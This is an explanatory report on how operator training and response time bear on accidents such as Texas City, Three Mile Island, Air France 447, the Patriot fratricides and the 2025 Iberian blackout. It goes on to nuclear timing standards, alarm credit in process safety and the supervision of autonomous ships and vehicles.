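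The staff often drained vessels. When liquid did collect in this drum, it was usually a water-based solution that doesn't burn, and several of them believed they were dealing with that solution again. Naphtha was flowing in at more than 18,700 barrels a day, while the closed drain could remove about 9,800. Two operators took a cover off a valve and let the liquid out onto the ground, where it caught fire at 6:46 and killed them both. At 7:04, the control room staff worked out where the liquid was coming from.

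The control room called and the field crew drained the drum as usual, but this time somebody needed to find the source and shut it off. This resembles the interference Rasmussen feared from over-learned routines. The refinery had no procedure for a full drum. It had a simulator for at least one other unit but none for the crude tower, whose operators often qualified with little or no experience of upsets.

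Even so, the CSB put more weight on equipment and on the decision to keep the tower running. It recommended engineered protection against overfilling that would not depend solely on people. After the fire, the refinery's new owner installed an automatic drain and limited how far the naphtha valve could open. It also wrote a rule, based partly on the tower's pressure, for when to shut the tower down or put it into a safe holding mode. Under that rule, the crew would have acted before noon, and the evening shift would not have had to diagnose an overflow.

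### Three Mile Island: trained to fear the wrong danger

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve on the pressuriser, which controls coolant pressure, opened as designed and then stuck open. The valve's panel light went out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.

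Emergency pumps automatically began injecting water about two minutes later. Within a few minutes, the crew had turned one off and reduced the flow from the other, because the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising. A high level normally means the whole system is full. In this case the leak was at the top of the pressuriser and steam was forming elsewhere, so water surged into the pressuriser while the reactor was running short of it.

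The crew had learned never to let the system "go solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely with water, leaving no steam to absorb changes in pressure. The plant's written procedures also forbade it. The rule makes sense in normal operation, when a small change in temperature could raise the pressure in a solid system too far. During a leak, however, a solid system is far less dangerous than an uncovered core. More practice of the same kind would only have made the crew quicker to turn off the pumps.

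*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling water running. It called the operators' training greatly deficient because it had concentrated on normal operation and the simulator could not reproduce this accident. It also criticised the procedures and the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

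The commission also found that the industry had missed a warning. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the request led to no new instructions.

A newly arrived supervisor got the crew to close a backup valve about two hours and 20 minutes after the leak began. By then the top of the core was uncovered and its fuel was starting to fail. The worst damage came soon afterwards, because closing the valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. Some of Roth and colleagues' simulator crews also abandoned a wrong explanation only when someone else suggested a better one.

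### Air France 447: practised at the wrong height

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and began to stall 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Reliable speed readings returned after about a minute, but the pilots never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

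Keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft flying. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its final report (2012) that neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually or deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised unreliable airspeed at low altitude, where the procedure can call for a steep climb. Stall training at the time was also done at low altitude. It mostly covered the first signs of a stall and taught pilots to add power and lose as little height as possible. In a full stall at high altitude, a pilot has to push the nose down and accept losing a lot of height. A training record could therefore list unreliable airspeed and stalls as practised, even though neither pilot had practised handling unreliable airspeed or a full stall at high altitude.

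The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the computer to treat as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct action seem like a mistake.

The BEA recommended training in manual flying and stalls at high altitude. It also asked regulators to review the logic of the stall warning and to consider giving pilots a direct display of the wing's angle to the airflow. It questioned the assumption, behind the safety case for such failures, that a crew would quickly recognise the problem and recall the procedure. The experiments with surprised pilots also give good reason to doubt that assumption.

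### Patriot: trained to trust the computer

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can detect, classify and fire at targets with very little human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard.

The Patriot system's computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew saw a missile symbol coming towards them, got no reply from the aircraft's identification equipment, which was not working, and had about a minute to decide. According to the British board of inquiry (2004), the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. The board also blamed overly broad rules for classifying missiles and the battery's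 lack of a full communications link, which would have given the crew a wider picture.

The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course if the crew had held their fire. Waiting would therefore have been the right decision, and faster reactions would not have helped. But the crew couldn't have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

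In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a missile battery whose computer misidentified an F/A-18 fighter jet as a ballistic missile. The commander ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to make it fire.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the incidents for the Army and later described them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor adequately prepared crews for it. Crews spent much of their training on drills, which made them fast at a fixed sequence of actions without teaching them to judge whether the computer was right. Hawley urged the Army to rethink what it automated and what it expected of operators, and to train crews for much deeper expertise. He warned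 that requiring a person to approve each shot gives little control if that person can't assess the computer's recommendation.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also called for more operator control and said this would require changes to software, displays and training. Training alone could help only to a limited extent, because a crew with a minute to decide might have time for one rehearsed check, such as whether the target's height and speed fit a missile, but hardly enough to work out from scratch why the classification might be wrong.

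### The Iberian blackout: too fast for anyone

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to excessive voltage but found no single cause.

Voltage tends to rise when power lines are lightly loaded. Grid operators can lower it with suitable generators or shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, many wind and solar generators did not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required, and staff had to switch the reactors by hand.

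Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, in order to protect themselves. Some of those that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more of them dropped out. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, gives the sequence:

- 12:32:57: 355 megawatts of generation disconnected around Granada
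- 12:33:16: another 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz
- 12:33:17: 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected

Automatic systems cut off customers to bring demand back into line with supply, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

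No operator could have stopped the collapse once it had begun. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The operators did not have time to switch in the rest by hand, as the trade magazine Power Magazine also concludes. Even the 90 seconds or so that Digital Substation gives for the whole cascade would hardly be enough to notice the voltage rise, choose which reactors to connect and switch them in. Rules on crediting operator action normally specify times in minutes.

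People had time to act earlier in the day. The voltage first varied significantly at about 10:30. Later that morning and around noon, power swung back and forth across the grid, and operators followed a procedure the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed for such oscillations. The procedure worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and had not reconnected them all. Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, calls this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage the direct cause of the blackout (Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*).

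The best chance to prevent the 2025 blackout in Spain may have come the night before. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, reports that one generator became unavailable that night and nobody replaced it. On the day of the blackout, Spain had fewer voltage-controlling units scheduled than on any earlier day that year.

Training might therefore have helped the people who planned the day's operations or managed the oscillations. An instructor could design an exercise in which damping the oscillations raises the voltage, and see whether trainees notice before generators start to disconnect. But this was the first European blackout of its kind, so few instructors would have thought of it beforehand. The panel's main recommendations cover voltage control, oscillations, generator protection, automatic defences and restoring power. EPRI's review has a section on operators' tools and proficiency.

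### Judging decisions when the ending is known

Anyone who reads about Texas City today knows that the tower was full, so the falling level reading looks suspicious to them in a way it did not to the operator, who saw what seemed an ordinary start-up. In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), people who learned how a historical event had ended thought that outcome had been more likely all along, and did not realise how much the knowledge had influenced them.

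Knowing what will happen also makes people faster. In January 2009 birds knocked out both engines of a US Airways jet that had just left LaGuardia in New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board later asked pilots to try returning to an airport in a simulator. They succeeded in eight of 15 valid attempts by turning back at once. When a pilot waited 35 seconds, to allow time to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the attempt failed.

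Investigators can limit hindsight bias by showing what people could see at each moment, as the CSB did by reproducing the Texas City operator's screen from 16 minutes before the explosion. They have less control over which events they investigate. Before Air France 447, other crews of similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude, and in all 13 of these events that the BEA examined, the crews kept control. The accident shows that trained pilots can lose control after losing these readings, but not that they usually do.

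Operators' departures from the written procedure can't by themselves explain the explosion at Texas City. Operators had also departed from it in most of the 19 start-ups over the previous five years, and none of those start-ups ended in a comparable disaster.

"Inadequate training" is an especially easy conclusion to reach, because after any accident an investigator can name something the operators didn't know. JPT's *Investigators Find Operating Training Deficiencies Contributed to Fatal Refinery Explosion* reports that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, found that BP had failed to train the workers adequately in the Toledo case. The CSB also criticised the training, but did not name it among its five contributing causes. Both could be right, because OSHA enforces a standard that requires training and looks for breaches of it, while the CSB asks more broadly what would have prevented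 the accident.

BP and the CSB also disagreed about Texas City. BP's own investigation stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, according to the trade magazine EHS Today (*BP*, 2005). The critical factors it identified included the start-up procedures and the "application of knowledge and skills", but also the design of the stack that released the liquid and the placing of workers' trailers nearby (Oil & Gas Journal, *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, 2006). The CSB objected that concentrating on the mistakes of operators and supervisors missed the organisational causes (quoted in EHS Today, *Anatomy of a Tragedy*). BP had an obvious interest in the first explanation, because the organisational causes included its own budget cuts.

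A finding about training is more convincing when investigators can say what the course should have taught and there is some evidence that people who know it act differently. At Texas City the missing lesson was clear, but nobody has tested whether operators who had been taught it would have used it when as tired as the crew was. Three Mile Island can be compared with at least one later case, in which another crew faced a stuck relief valve after the industry had changed its training and procedures.

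### A rescue at Davis-Besse

That crew worked at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977. *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), by the NRC's investigation team, describes the night of 9 June 1985. One of the two main feedwater pumps failed, the reactor tripped, and the other pump soon lost its steam supply. An operator tried to start the emergency feedwater by hand but pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut off the emergency feedwater to both steam generators. The crew soon corrected the mistake, but by then both emergency pumps had tripped and the valves would not reopen from the control room.

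Operators ran to the equipment, opened valves by hand and got the emergency pumps going again. Another crew member started a small start-up pump. Water reached the steam generators again after about 12 minutes. Meanwhile, the pressuriser's relief valve opened three times and failed to close properly after the third. An operator closed the backup valve as a precaution, which the Three Mile Island crew had taken more than two hours to do.

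The NRC team credited the operators' training and their knowledge of the procedures, the plant's systems and specific equipment. Much of that knowledge was about machinery outside the control room, including how to reset a tripped pump by hand. The operators responded quickly to the relief valve partly because of their training, but the industry had also improved its procedures and instruments since 1979, and every reactor operator in the country knew what had happened at Three Mile Island.

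The crew's success also makes their decisions look better. As the steam generators boiled dry, the written procedure called for cooling the reactor directly, by injecting water and letting it out through the relief valve. The shift supervisor held off because this would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and he expected the feedwater to return soon, which it did. If the pumps had not restarted, the investigators might well have listed his decision to wait among the causes of an accident and recommended more training.

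## How much time people need, and when they are too slow

Designers have to decide which emergencies they can leave to operators and which need automatic protection. They compare the time available, which is how long a person has before harm occurs, with the time required, which is how long detection, diagnosis and action take together. Engineers can usually calculate the time available from the physics of the plant, but finding the time required means measuring how long people take.

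### Timing nuclear crews

In the early 1980s Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a programme of such measurements for the NRC. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) reports one series, in which 24 groups of four or five people each faced up to ten faults in a boiling-water reactor simulator. The groups were on refresher courses and did not know which fault was coming. The simulator's computer logged every switch movement, and the researchers measured the time from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the first significant action.

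They wanted to test a draft design standard called N660. Under the draft, designers could not count on any operator action in the first five minutes after the alarm for a fairly common fault. For rarer and more serious events, that period was 10 or 20 minutes.

| Fault | Half of crews acted within | 95% of crews acted within | Wait in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump fails | 10 s | 54 s | 5 min |
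| Condenser tube leaks | 75 s | 321 s | 5 min |
| Condenser loses vacuum | 185 s | 386 s | 5 min |
| Plant loses outside power | 12 s | 54 s | 10 min |
| Steam relief valve fails | 89 s | 349 s | 10 min |
| Fuel is damaged | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |

The crews responded fastest to the most serious event, although the draft assumed that people need longer for rarer, more dangerous ones. Its alarm was unmistakable, and they had memorized the first actions. They took longer to respond to the relief valve failure because someone had to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder to find out which valve had failed. For the loss of vacuum, timing started at the fault itself, and nearly every crew acted before any alarm sounded. These results suggest that moving an instrument can save more time than assuming a slower operator. Beare and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show how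 fear affects people in a real accident.

Crews also took very different times to respond to the same fault. When the feedwater pump failed, the fastest crew acted in two seconds and the slowest in 78. The times fitted a lognormal distribution, in which most responses are fairly quick but a few, which matter most for safety, are very slow.

In another exercise, the main feedwater controller failed and the reactor's water level began to rise. One crew switched to manual within four seconds and kept control. Eight crews were too slow to prevent the reactor from tripping.

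Acting quickly didn't seem to make crews careless. Faster crews skipped slightly fewer steps, though the difference could be due to chance. Overall, crews left out 33 of the 614 switch operations that their procedures plainly required, or 5.4 per cent. Many of the omissions were minor housekeeping tasks, and one skipped step could count as several omissions.

A designer can't simply use these times in a safety analysis. The researchers timed the first action, not the completed response. The four or five people watching were waiting for something to go wrong, and timing stopped when the quickest of them acted. A real control room usually had only two or three operators per reactor.

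Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, compared the simulator results with records from working plants. Experienced operators of boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the plants. If that factor also applied to the slowest crews, their 54 seconds for the failed pump would become more than five minutes in a plant, longer than the draft standard's wait. The comparison is only suggestive, because staff often wrote up real events afterwards and rounded the times to the nearest minute. For less experienced crews at pressurised-water reactors, the programme found no such advantage in the simulator.

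*Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the programme's final report by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, presents a computer model built from the measurements. In the model, the plant sets a deadline and the crew has a distribution of possible completion times. The proportion of that distribution beyond the deadline is the chance that the crew is too late.

### How long the plant must cope alone

The draft became the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8. Designers use it to decide whether an operator may perform a safety action or equipment must do it. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the times in the standard's 1994 edition.

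| Expected frequency at one reactor | Time for diagnosis | Time for action | Total for a single switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 min, plus 1 per switch | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 min, plus 1 per switch | 14 min |
| Once in 100 to 1 million years | 20 min | 5 min, plus 1 per switch | 26 min |

If harm would occur before the total time has passed, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. The standard still gives people more time for rarer events, although the Oak Ridge crews had not taken longer to respond to them.

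Regulators can also reach different answers for the same accident. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. South Korean safety analyses assumed that operators did nothing for 30 minutes. The NRC accepted operator action after 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were based. The standard would give seven or 14 minutes, depending on how common the analyst thinks such breaks are. Lee and colleagues regard 30 minutes as too conservative because it makes the calculated consequences worse. But the longer assumption helps supervisors, because the plant has to withstand 30 minutes in which they may still be working out what is wrong.

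These minutes are allowances for designers, so a crew that can finish in four minutes shouldn't wait for seven. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering information service, the criteria in an older edition are not a basis for setting action times in procedures or training.

Even when there is enough time, the standard allows an operator to take a safety action only if one mistaken switch movement would not push the plant past its design limits, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). The notice adds that operator action cannot replace automatic protection of a plant's safety limits. NRC issued it because some companies had begun to rely on people where their designs had relied on equipment, or had shortened the time people would have to act.

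At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank after a leak. When the tank runs low, the crew has to switch the pumps to water collected inside the containment building. In 1996 the company changed the procedure, assuming that after a small leak the crew would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch. It had tested crews in a simulator, but a good simulator time is evidence only for the conditions the simulator can reproduce, and this one could not reproduce the worst case, in which a particular valve failed to close. NRC also objected that the analysis left out the time operators might lose through ordinary mistakes.

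For more than 20 years, NRC considered making a time criterion compulsory. In an early cost estimate, described in NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed that trained operators would fail one time in 100 in the stressful early part of an emergency, and automatic controls one time in 10,000. They estimated that automating more actions at 143 plants would cost $72 million. In 1995 the staff proposed settling the matter by endorsing ANSI/ANS-58.8, but NRC's advisers objected because they could not review the technical basis for the standard's times. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) recalls that objection and supports NRC's decision to close the question with no new requirement.

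NRC's reasons included better training, plant-specific simulators and symptom-based procedures, which it in effect accepted as enough for existing reactors. It cited requirements that companies now had to meet, not measurements showing that crews had become faster. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time such actions need, so a company has to check its assumptions against its own plant.

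### What an alarm is worth in a process plant

Chemical plants and refineries usually approach the question with layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Analysts multiply failure rates, as in the earlier calculation for the vessel, and normally count an operator's response to an alarm as a tenfold cut in risk.

*Saved by the Bell*, a paper by the safety consultancy exida, allows that credit only if the operator has more than 20 minutes to shut the process down, has trained for the response, has ample indications of the problem and is always monitoring the process. For alarms that are relied on more heavily, HSE guidance calls for a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and for the company to state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

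An operator's deadline often comes before the accident. PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, describes the usual sequence as an alarm, then an automatic trip, then an unsafe state. An operator who wants to prevent a shutdown must act between the alarm and the trip.

The alarm must also be independent of the fault. In a worked example by the Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, operators must switch to another tank before the one in use runs low. The ordinary level alarm gets no credit because the level reading is part of the cause. A separate transmitter with its own alarm may get credit, since it leaves more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. The same rule excludes an alarm that shares the vessel's stuck sensor.

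Practice varies more than these rules suggest. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some analysts give an alarm no credit, while others claim that it reduces risk by a factor of more than ten. One reason may be that the main international standard mentions human factors but gives little guidance on including them in the analysis, according to slides by Chambers (2016) of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory. Another paper, *LOPA*, warns that the simple arithmetic can give a false sense of security. An analyst can claim a factor of ten even when nobody has timed the operator.

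### The vessel against the clock

The vessel with the stuck level sensor shows how training and time interact. All the numbers here are invented. The vessel has a cross-sectional area of 10 square metres, and 0.05 cubic metres more liquid enters each second than leaves, so the level rises by 5 millimetres a second. The liquid starts 2 metres below the top, so the vessel overflows after 400 seconds. An independent alarm sounds when the level has risen 1 metre, which leaves the operator 200 seconds to prevent the overflow.

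Suppose an operator's median response time is 120 seconds, so that half of all responses are faster. Suppose also that the times are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The chance of being too slow is then

1 − Φ( ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ 0.6 )

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For this operator, 200 ÷ 120 is 1.67, its natural logarithm is 0.51, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.85. About 20 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point.

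| Case | Time available | Median response | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 s | 120 s | about 20% |
| Training halves the median | 200 s | 60 s | about 2% |
| No training, vessel with twice the area | 400 s | 120 s | about 2% |
| Trained operator, process 20 times faster | 10 s | 60 s | over 99% |
| Response needed to restore the earlier result | 10 s | 3 s | about 2% |

In the slow vessel, training cuts failures by nine tenths without any change to the plant. A vessel with twice the area would cut an untrained operator's failures by the same amount, because the failure rate depends only on the ratio of the two times. Engineers could also move the alarm so that it sounds after a quarter of the rise, which would give the untrained operator 300 seconds and make them late about 6 per cent of the time.

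In the fast process, the same training is almost useless. Even an operator with a median response time of 3 seconds would be too late more than a quarter of the time. To achieve that median, the operator would have to hear the alarm, understand it and move the valve within 3 seconds in half of all cases. In the quickest of the Oak Ridge exercises, half the crews needed about seven seconds just to make their first move, with several people in the room expecting a fault.

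The spread of 0.6 is a fairly generous assumption. The times Beare and colleagues report for ten faults imply spreads from about 0.45 to 1.3. With a spread of 0.9, the trained operator in the slow vessel would be late 9 per cent of the time instead of 2. Training can therefore help by making slow responses rarer, even if the typical response gets no faster. If the untrained operator kept the 120-second median but halved the spread to 0.3, they would be late about 4 per cent of the time instead of 20. An instructor who reports only a crew's average time would miss this improvement.

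The calculation leaves out other ways to fail. An operator may act promptly on the wrong valve or never notice the alarm, and a valve that takes 20 seconds to close leaves the operator only 180 of the 200 seconds. Analysts still assume one failure in ten when an operator has 20 minutes. Even the untrained operator in this example would almost never be late with that much time, so the allowance mostly has to cover other kinds of mistakes. By exida's rule, the vessel's alarm would earn no credit, because 200 seconds is far too short. The company would need a trip, and the operator's quick response would mainly prevent unnecessary shutdowns.

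### The work left for people

When a process leaves people ten seconds to respond, equipment has to act first, as Bainbridge argued for failures that develop within seconds. People can still affect the outcome, mostly through what they do when they aren't under that time limit.

Supervisors can choose the plant's limits before it starts. In the fast vessel, the level rises 10 centimetres a second. If the feed valve takes three seconds to close, up to 30 centimetres more liquid may enter after the trip, so the trip point must be at least that far below the top. A 10-centimetre margin gives 20 seconds in the slow vessel, but the fast one would overflow. Training for this job means working through such calculations and studying past trips, and reaction drills would add little. Similarly, the rules a Patriot battery used to classify missiles were easier to correct before the war than in the minute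 before firing.

During normal operation, supervisors can look for slow changes that make a fast failure more likely. The readings from two level sensors may drift apart over a week, or a valve may take longer to close at each test. The final cascade of the Iberian blackout took seconds, but it followed a morning of unsteady voltage. As an exercise, instructors could give trainees several weeks of plant records and ask them which safeguard is getting weaker.

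People can also order a stop while the plant still looks healthy, for example because a trip is out of service. They need the authority to do it and a rule for when, since nothing visible has gone wrong and stopping costs money. An instructor can test this by having a manager phone to ask for one more hour of production.

After a trip, the crew must find out what happened, make sure that the plant is stable and decide whether to restart. They usually have more time for this work than for the initial response, and people do a larger share of it. In its cost estimate for automation, NRC assumed that operators carried out 10 per cent of emergency actions in the early stage and 50 per cent later. It also assumed that they failed one time in 1,000 in the later stage, a tenth of the rate under the initial stress. These were planning assumptions, but they support training people thoroughly for recovery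 even when equipment handles the first minutes.

### Reactors that need nobody to limit an accident

In the United States, the new rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, make this division of labour part of licensing. The NRC had approved them by early April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies can still choose to apply under the older rules instead. The proposed rules drew 152 submissions containing 915 comments (NRC, 2026).

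Part 53 allows generally licensed reactor operators at self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which are plants that don't depend on people to carry out their core safety functions. A general licence covers everyone who meets the conditions in the rule, so NRC doesn't examine and license each operator for a particular plant the way it does under Part 55.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires operators to have initial and continuing training, which the company must derive through the systems approach. Trainees must handle the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. The company sets an initial examination and later requalification examinations. NRC must approve the programme and may send someone to watch. An operator who fails requalification must stop work until they retrain and pass.

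The section lets the company set the interval between these examinations in its approved programme. It also requires a programme to keep operators proficient in their duties and familiar with the state of the plant.

The rule shows that people still need training when they have no time-critical actions to take, but the source of the content changes. If the job analysis includes no emergency action for the operator, the company has less reason to rehearse emergencies and more reason to teach limits, maintenance and recovery. According to Orrick, Part 53 also permits some remote operation, smaller crews on more automated plants and automatic changes in output to suit the grid. A supervisor may therefore have less contact with the plant as well as less to do. The rules are too new for any operating record to show whether their lighter arrangements work.

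### Faults the protection was not built for

The case for automatic protection is strongest for faults that its designers foresaw. The NRC assumes that equipment is 100 times more reliable than an operator under stress. But suppose one emergency in 1,000 is one that the protection can't handle. The overall failure rate would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and almost all the failures would come from unforeseen faults. The equipment would still fail only about one-ninth as often as the operator, so this is a reason to supplement automatic protection, not to replace it with people.

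Orrick notes that Part 53 drops the older requirement to design around predefined failures and relies on a broader analysis of risk. This analysis may catch combinations of failures that a fixed list would miss, but foresight becomes especially important because the claim that nobody needs to act depends on the quality of the analysis.

Layers of protection can also fail together. Equipment that has to do something, such as inject water, depends on power and other supplies, which HSE identifies as a particular source of shared failures. A single power cut could stop the pump and also blank the screens the supervisor needs in order to respond.

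Other failures stay hidden until somebody needs the equipment. If a high-level switch fails unnoticed once in ten years on average, and the company tests it once a year, it will be out of action for about half a year per failure, or 5 per cent of the time overall. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. The safety of this very fast system therefore depends on a technician doing a dull job properly and on schedule. At Buncefield, the independent switch did not work because a padlock was missing.

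Protection can also cause harm when it works as designed. In one steam system described in PTQ, a loss of supply could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns across a refinery. Each trip protects its own unit, but the crew then has to deal with many units stopping at once. In the Iberian blackout, generators that disconnected to protect themselves helped bring down the grid.

Unforeseen faults are a good reason to keep an operator ready to step in, as defenders of human oversight often argue, but only if the faults develop slowly. When a reactor heats up over hours, its crew has time to reason about a new problem, call for help and improvise. A company that had trained its operators only to watch would waste that time. An operator at the controls gives almost no protection against a new fault that does its damage in ten seconds. The vessel calculation applies even more strongly to such a fault,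 because the operator also has to work out what is happening. It is better to slow the process, limit how much harm it can do at once, or not build it.

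## What is known about supervisors of autonomous ships, vehicles and plants

By late 2026, some people were already supervising machines that choose their own actions. Driverless cars and a few ships request help from staff in control centres, and at a Japanese chemical plant, AI sets valves that operators used to adjust by hand. The table's entries for Waymo, an American robotaxi company, and ENEOS Materials, the chemical plant's operator, are based on company statements.

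| Job | Who decides what | Machines per person | Training | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator of a ship | The ship or the operator steers, and the operator takes over in trouble | Up to six in one proposal | Usually a seafarer's certificate, plus courses that vary by country | The ship should enter a planned fallback state if it can't stay within its limits |
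| Remote assistant at Waymo | The car drives, and the assistant answers its questions | About 40 | Set by the company | The car waits or finds its own solution |
| Technical supervisor in Germany | The vehicle drives, and the supervisor approves unusual manoeuvres and can switch it off | No fixed legal limit | A technical qualification and the manufacturer's course | The vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop |
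| Control-room operator at ENEOS Materials | AI sets the valves on one column, and operators supervise it | One column, plus other equipment | Set by the company | The AI keeps controlling the column |

### Ships supervised from the shore

Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), an announcement by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice president of ABS, which certifies ships, writes that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

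Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes vessels that navigate by themselves and notify navigators ashore when they need support, so one shore crew can monitor several at once. In job descriptions from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), senior staff manage a whole fleet and take direct control of a single ship in an emergency. They may know little about that ship's recent state when they have to make this switch.

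*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a proposal for one operator to supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. If a fault began at a random moment and set off no alarm, the operator would take about 21 minutes on average, and up to 50, to look at that ship. At 12 knots, a ship covers about four nautical miles in 21 minutes. Such a delay may be harmless in mid-ocean but not near a coast, so the scheme relies on alarms as much as on the operator.

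Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found little evidence from real operation. They report that monitoring even one uncrewed ship is difficult with current displays. In one simulator test they describe, an operator avoided another ship first with radar alone and then with radar and a limited camera view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was the safer manoeuvre. Some mistakes that seem to result from poor training may therefore happen because operators lack the information they need.

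### A five-minute lesson and a drifting compass

Researchers at Newcastle University tested whether brief training helps officers notice an autopilot fault. In *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), 60 seafarers kept a 30-minute watch in a bridge simulator. Half were qualified officers, and half were cadets with at least a year at sea. Beforehand, 30 watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias, and the other 30 watched a five-minute video about autopilots, electronic charts and radar.

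After twelve and a half minutes, the compass guiding the autopilot began to drift, turning the ship off course by one degree a minute. A second compass still worked. If nobody had corrected the course after another twelve and a half minutes, an alarm warned that the ship was too far from its planned track. Participants also had paperwork and unrelated alarms to deal with.

Fifteen of the 30 people who saw the video on complacency noticed the fault, as did three of the 30 who saw the technical video. Only nine of the 60 noticed it before the alarm, and the fastest took 6 minutes 39 seconds. Eight switched the autopilot to the working compass, and three completed the full diagnosis.

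The gap between the groups is large and seems to conflict with the Berlin experiment in which a warning alone had little effect. But every participant saw one of the videos, so the technical one may have made people trust the autopilot more. Participants who watched the video on complacency also got a hint, minutes before the exercise, that the automation might fail. The researchers suggest repeating the test an hour, a day or a week after training.

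*Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incident* (July 2026) gives some support to the same kind of training. In this simulator study, seafarers were given false satellite positions. Those who had received help with situation awareness performed better overall and completed more safe passages.

### Does simulator training make people trust automation too much?

Zhang and colleagues warn that simulator training can foster "implicit trust" in automation. They base this on a British study in which navigators faced simulated cyber-attacks. In an earlier stage of that study, described in 2022 slides by Palbar Misas, 75 participants worked in groups of five or six. The later study describes them as final-year cadets and adds a small second group that included a marine pilot and several younger navigators.

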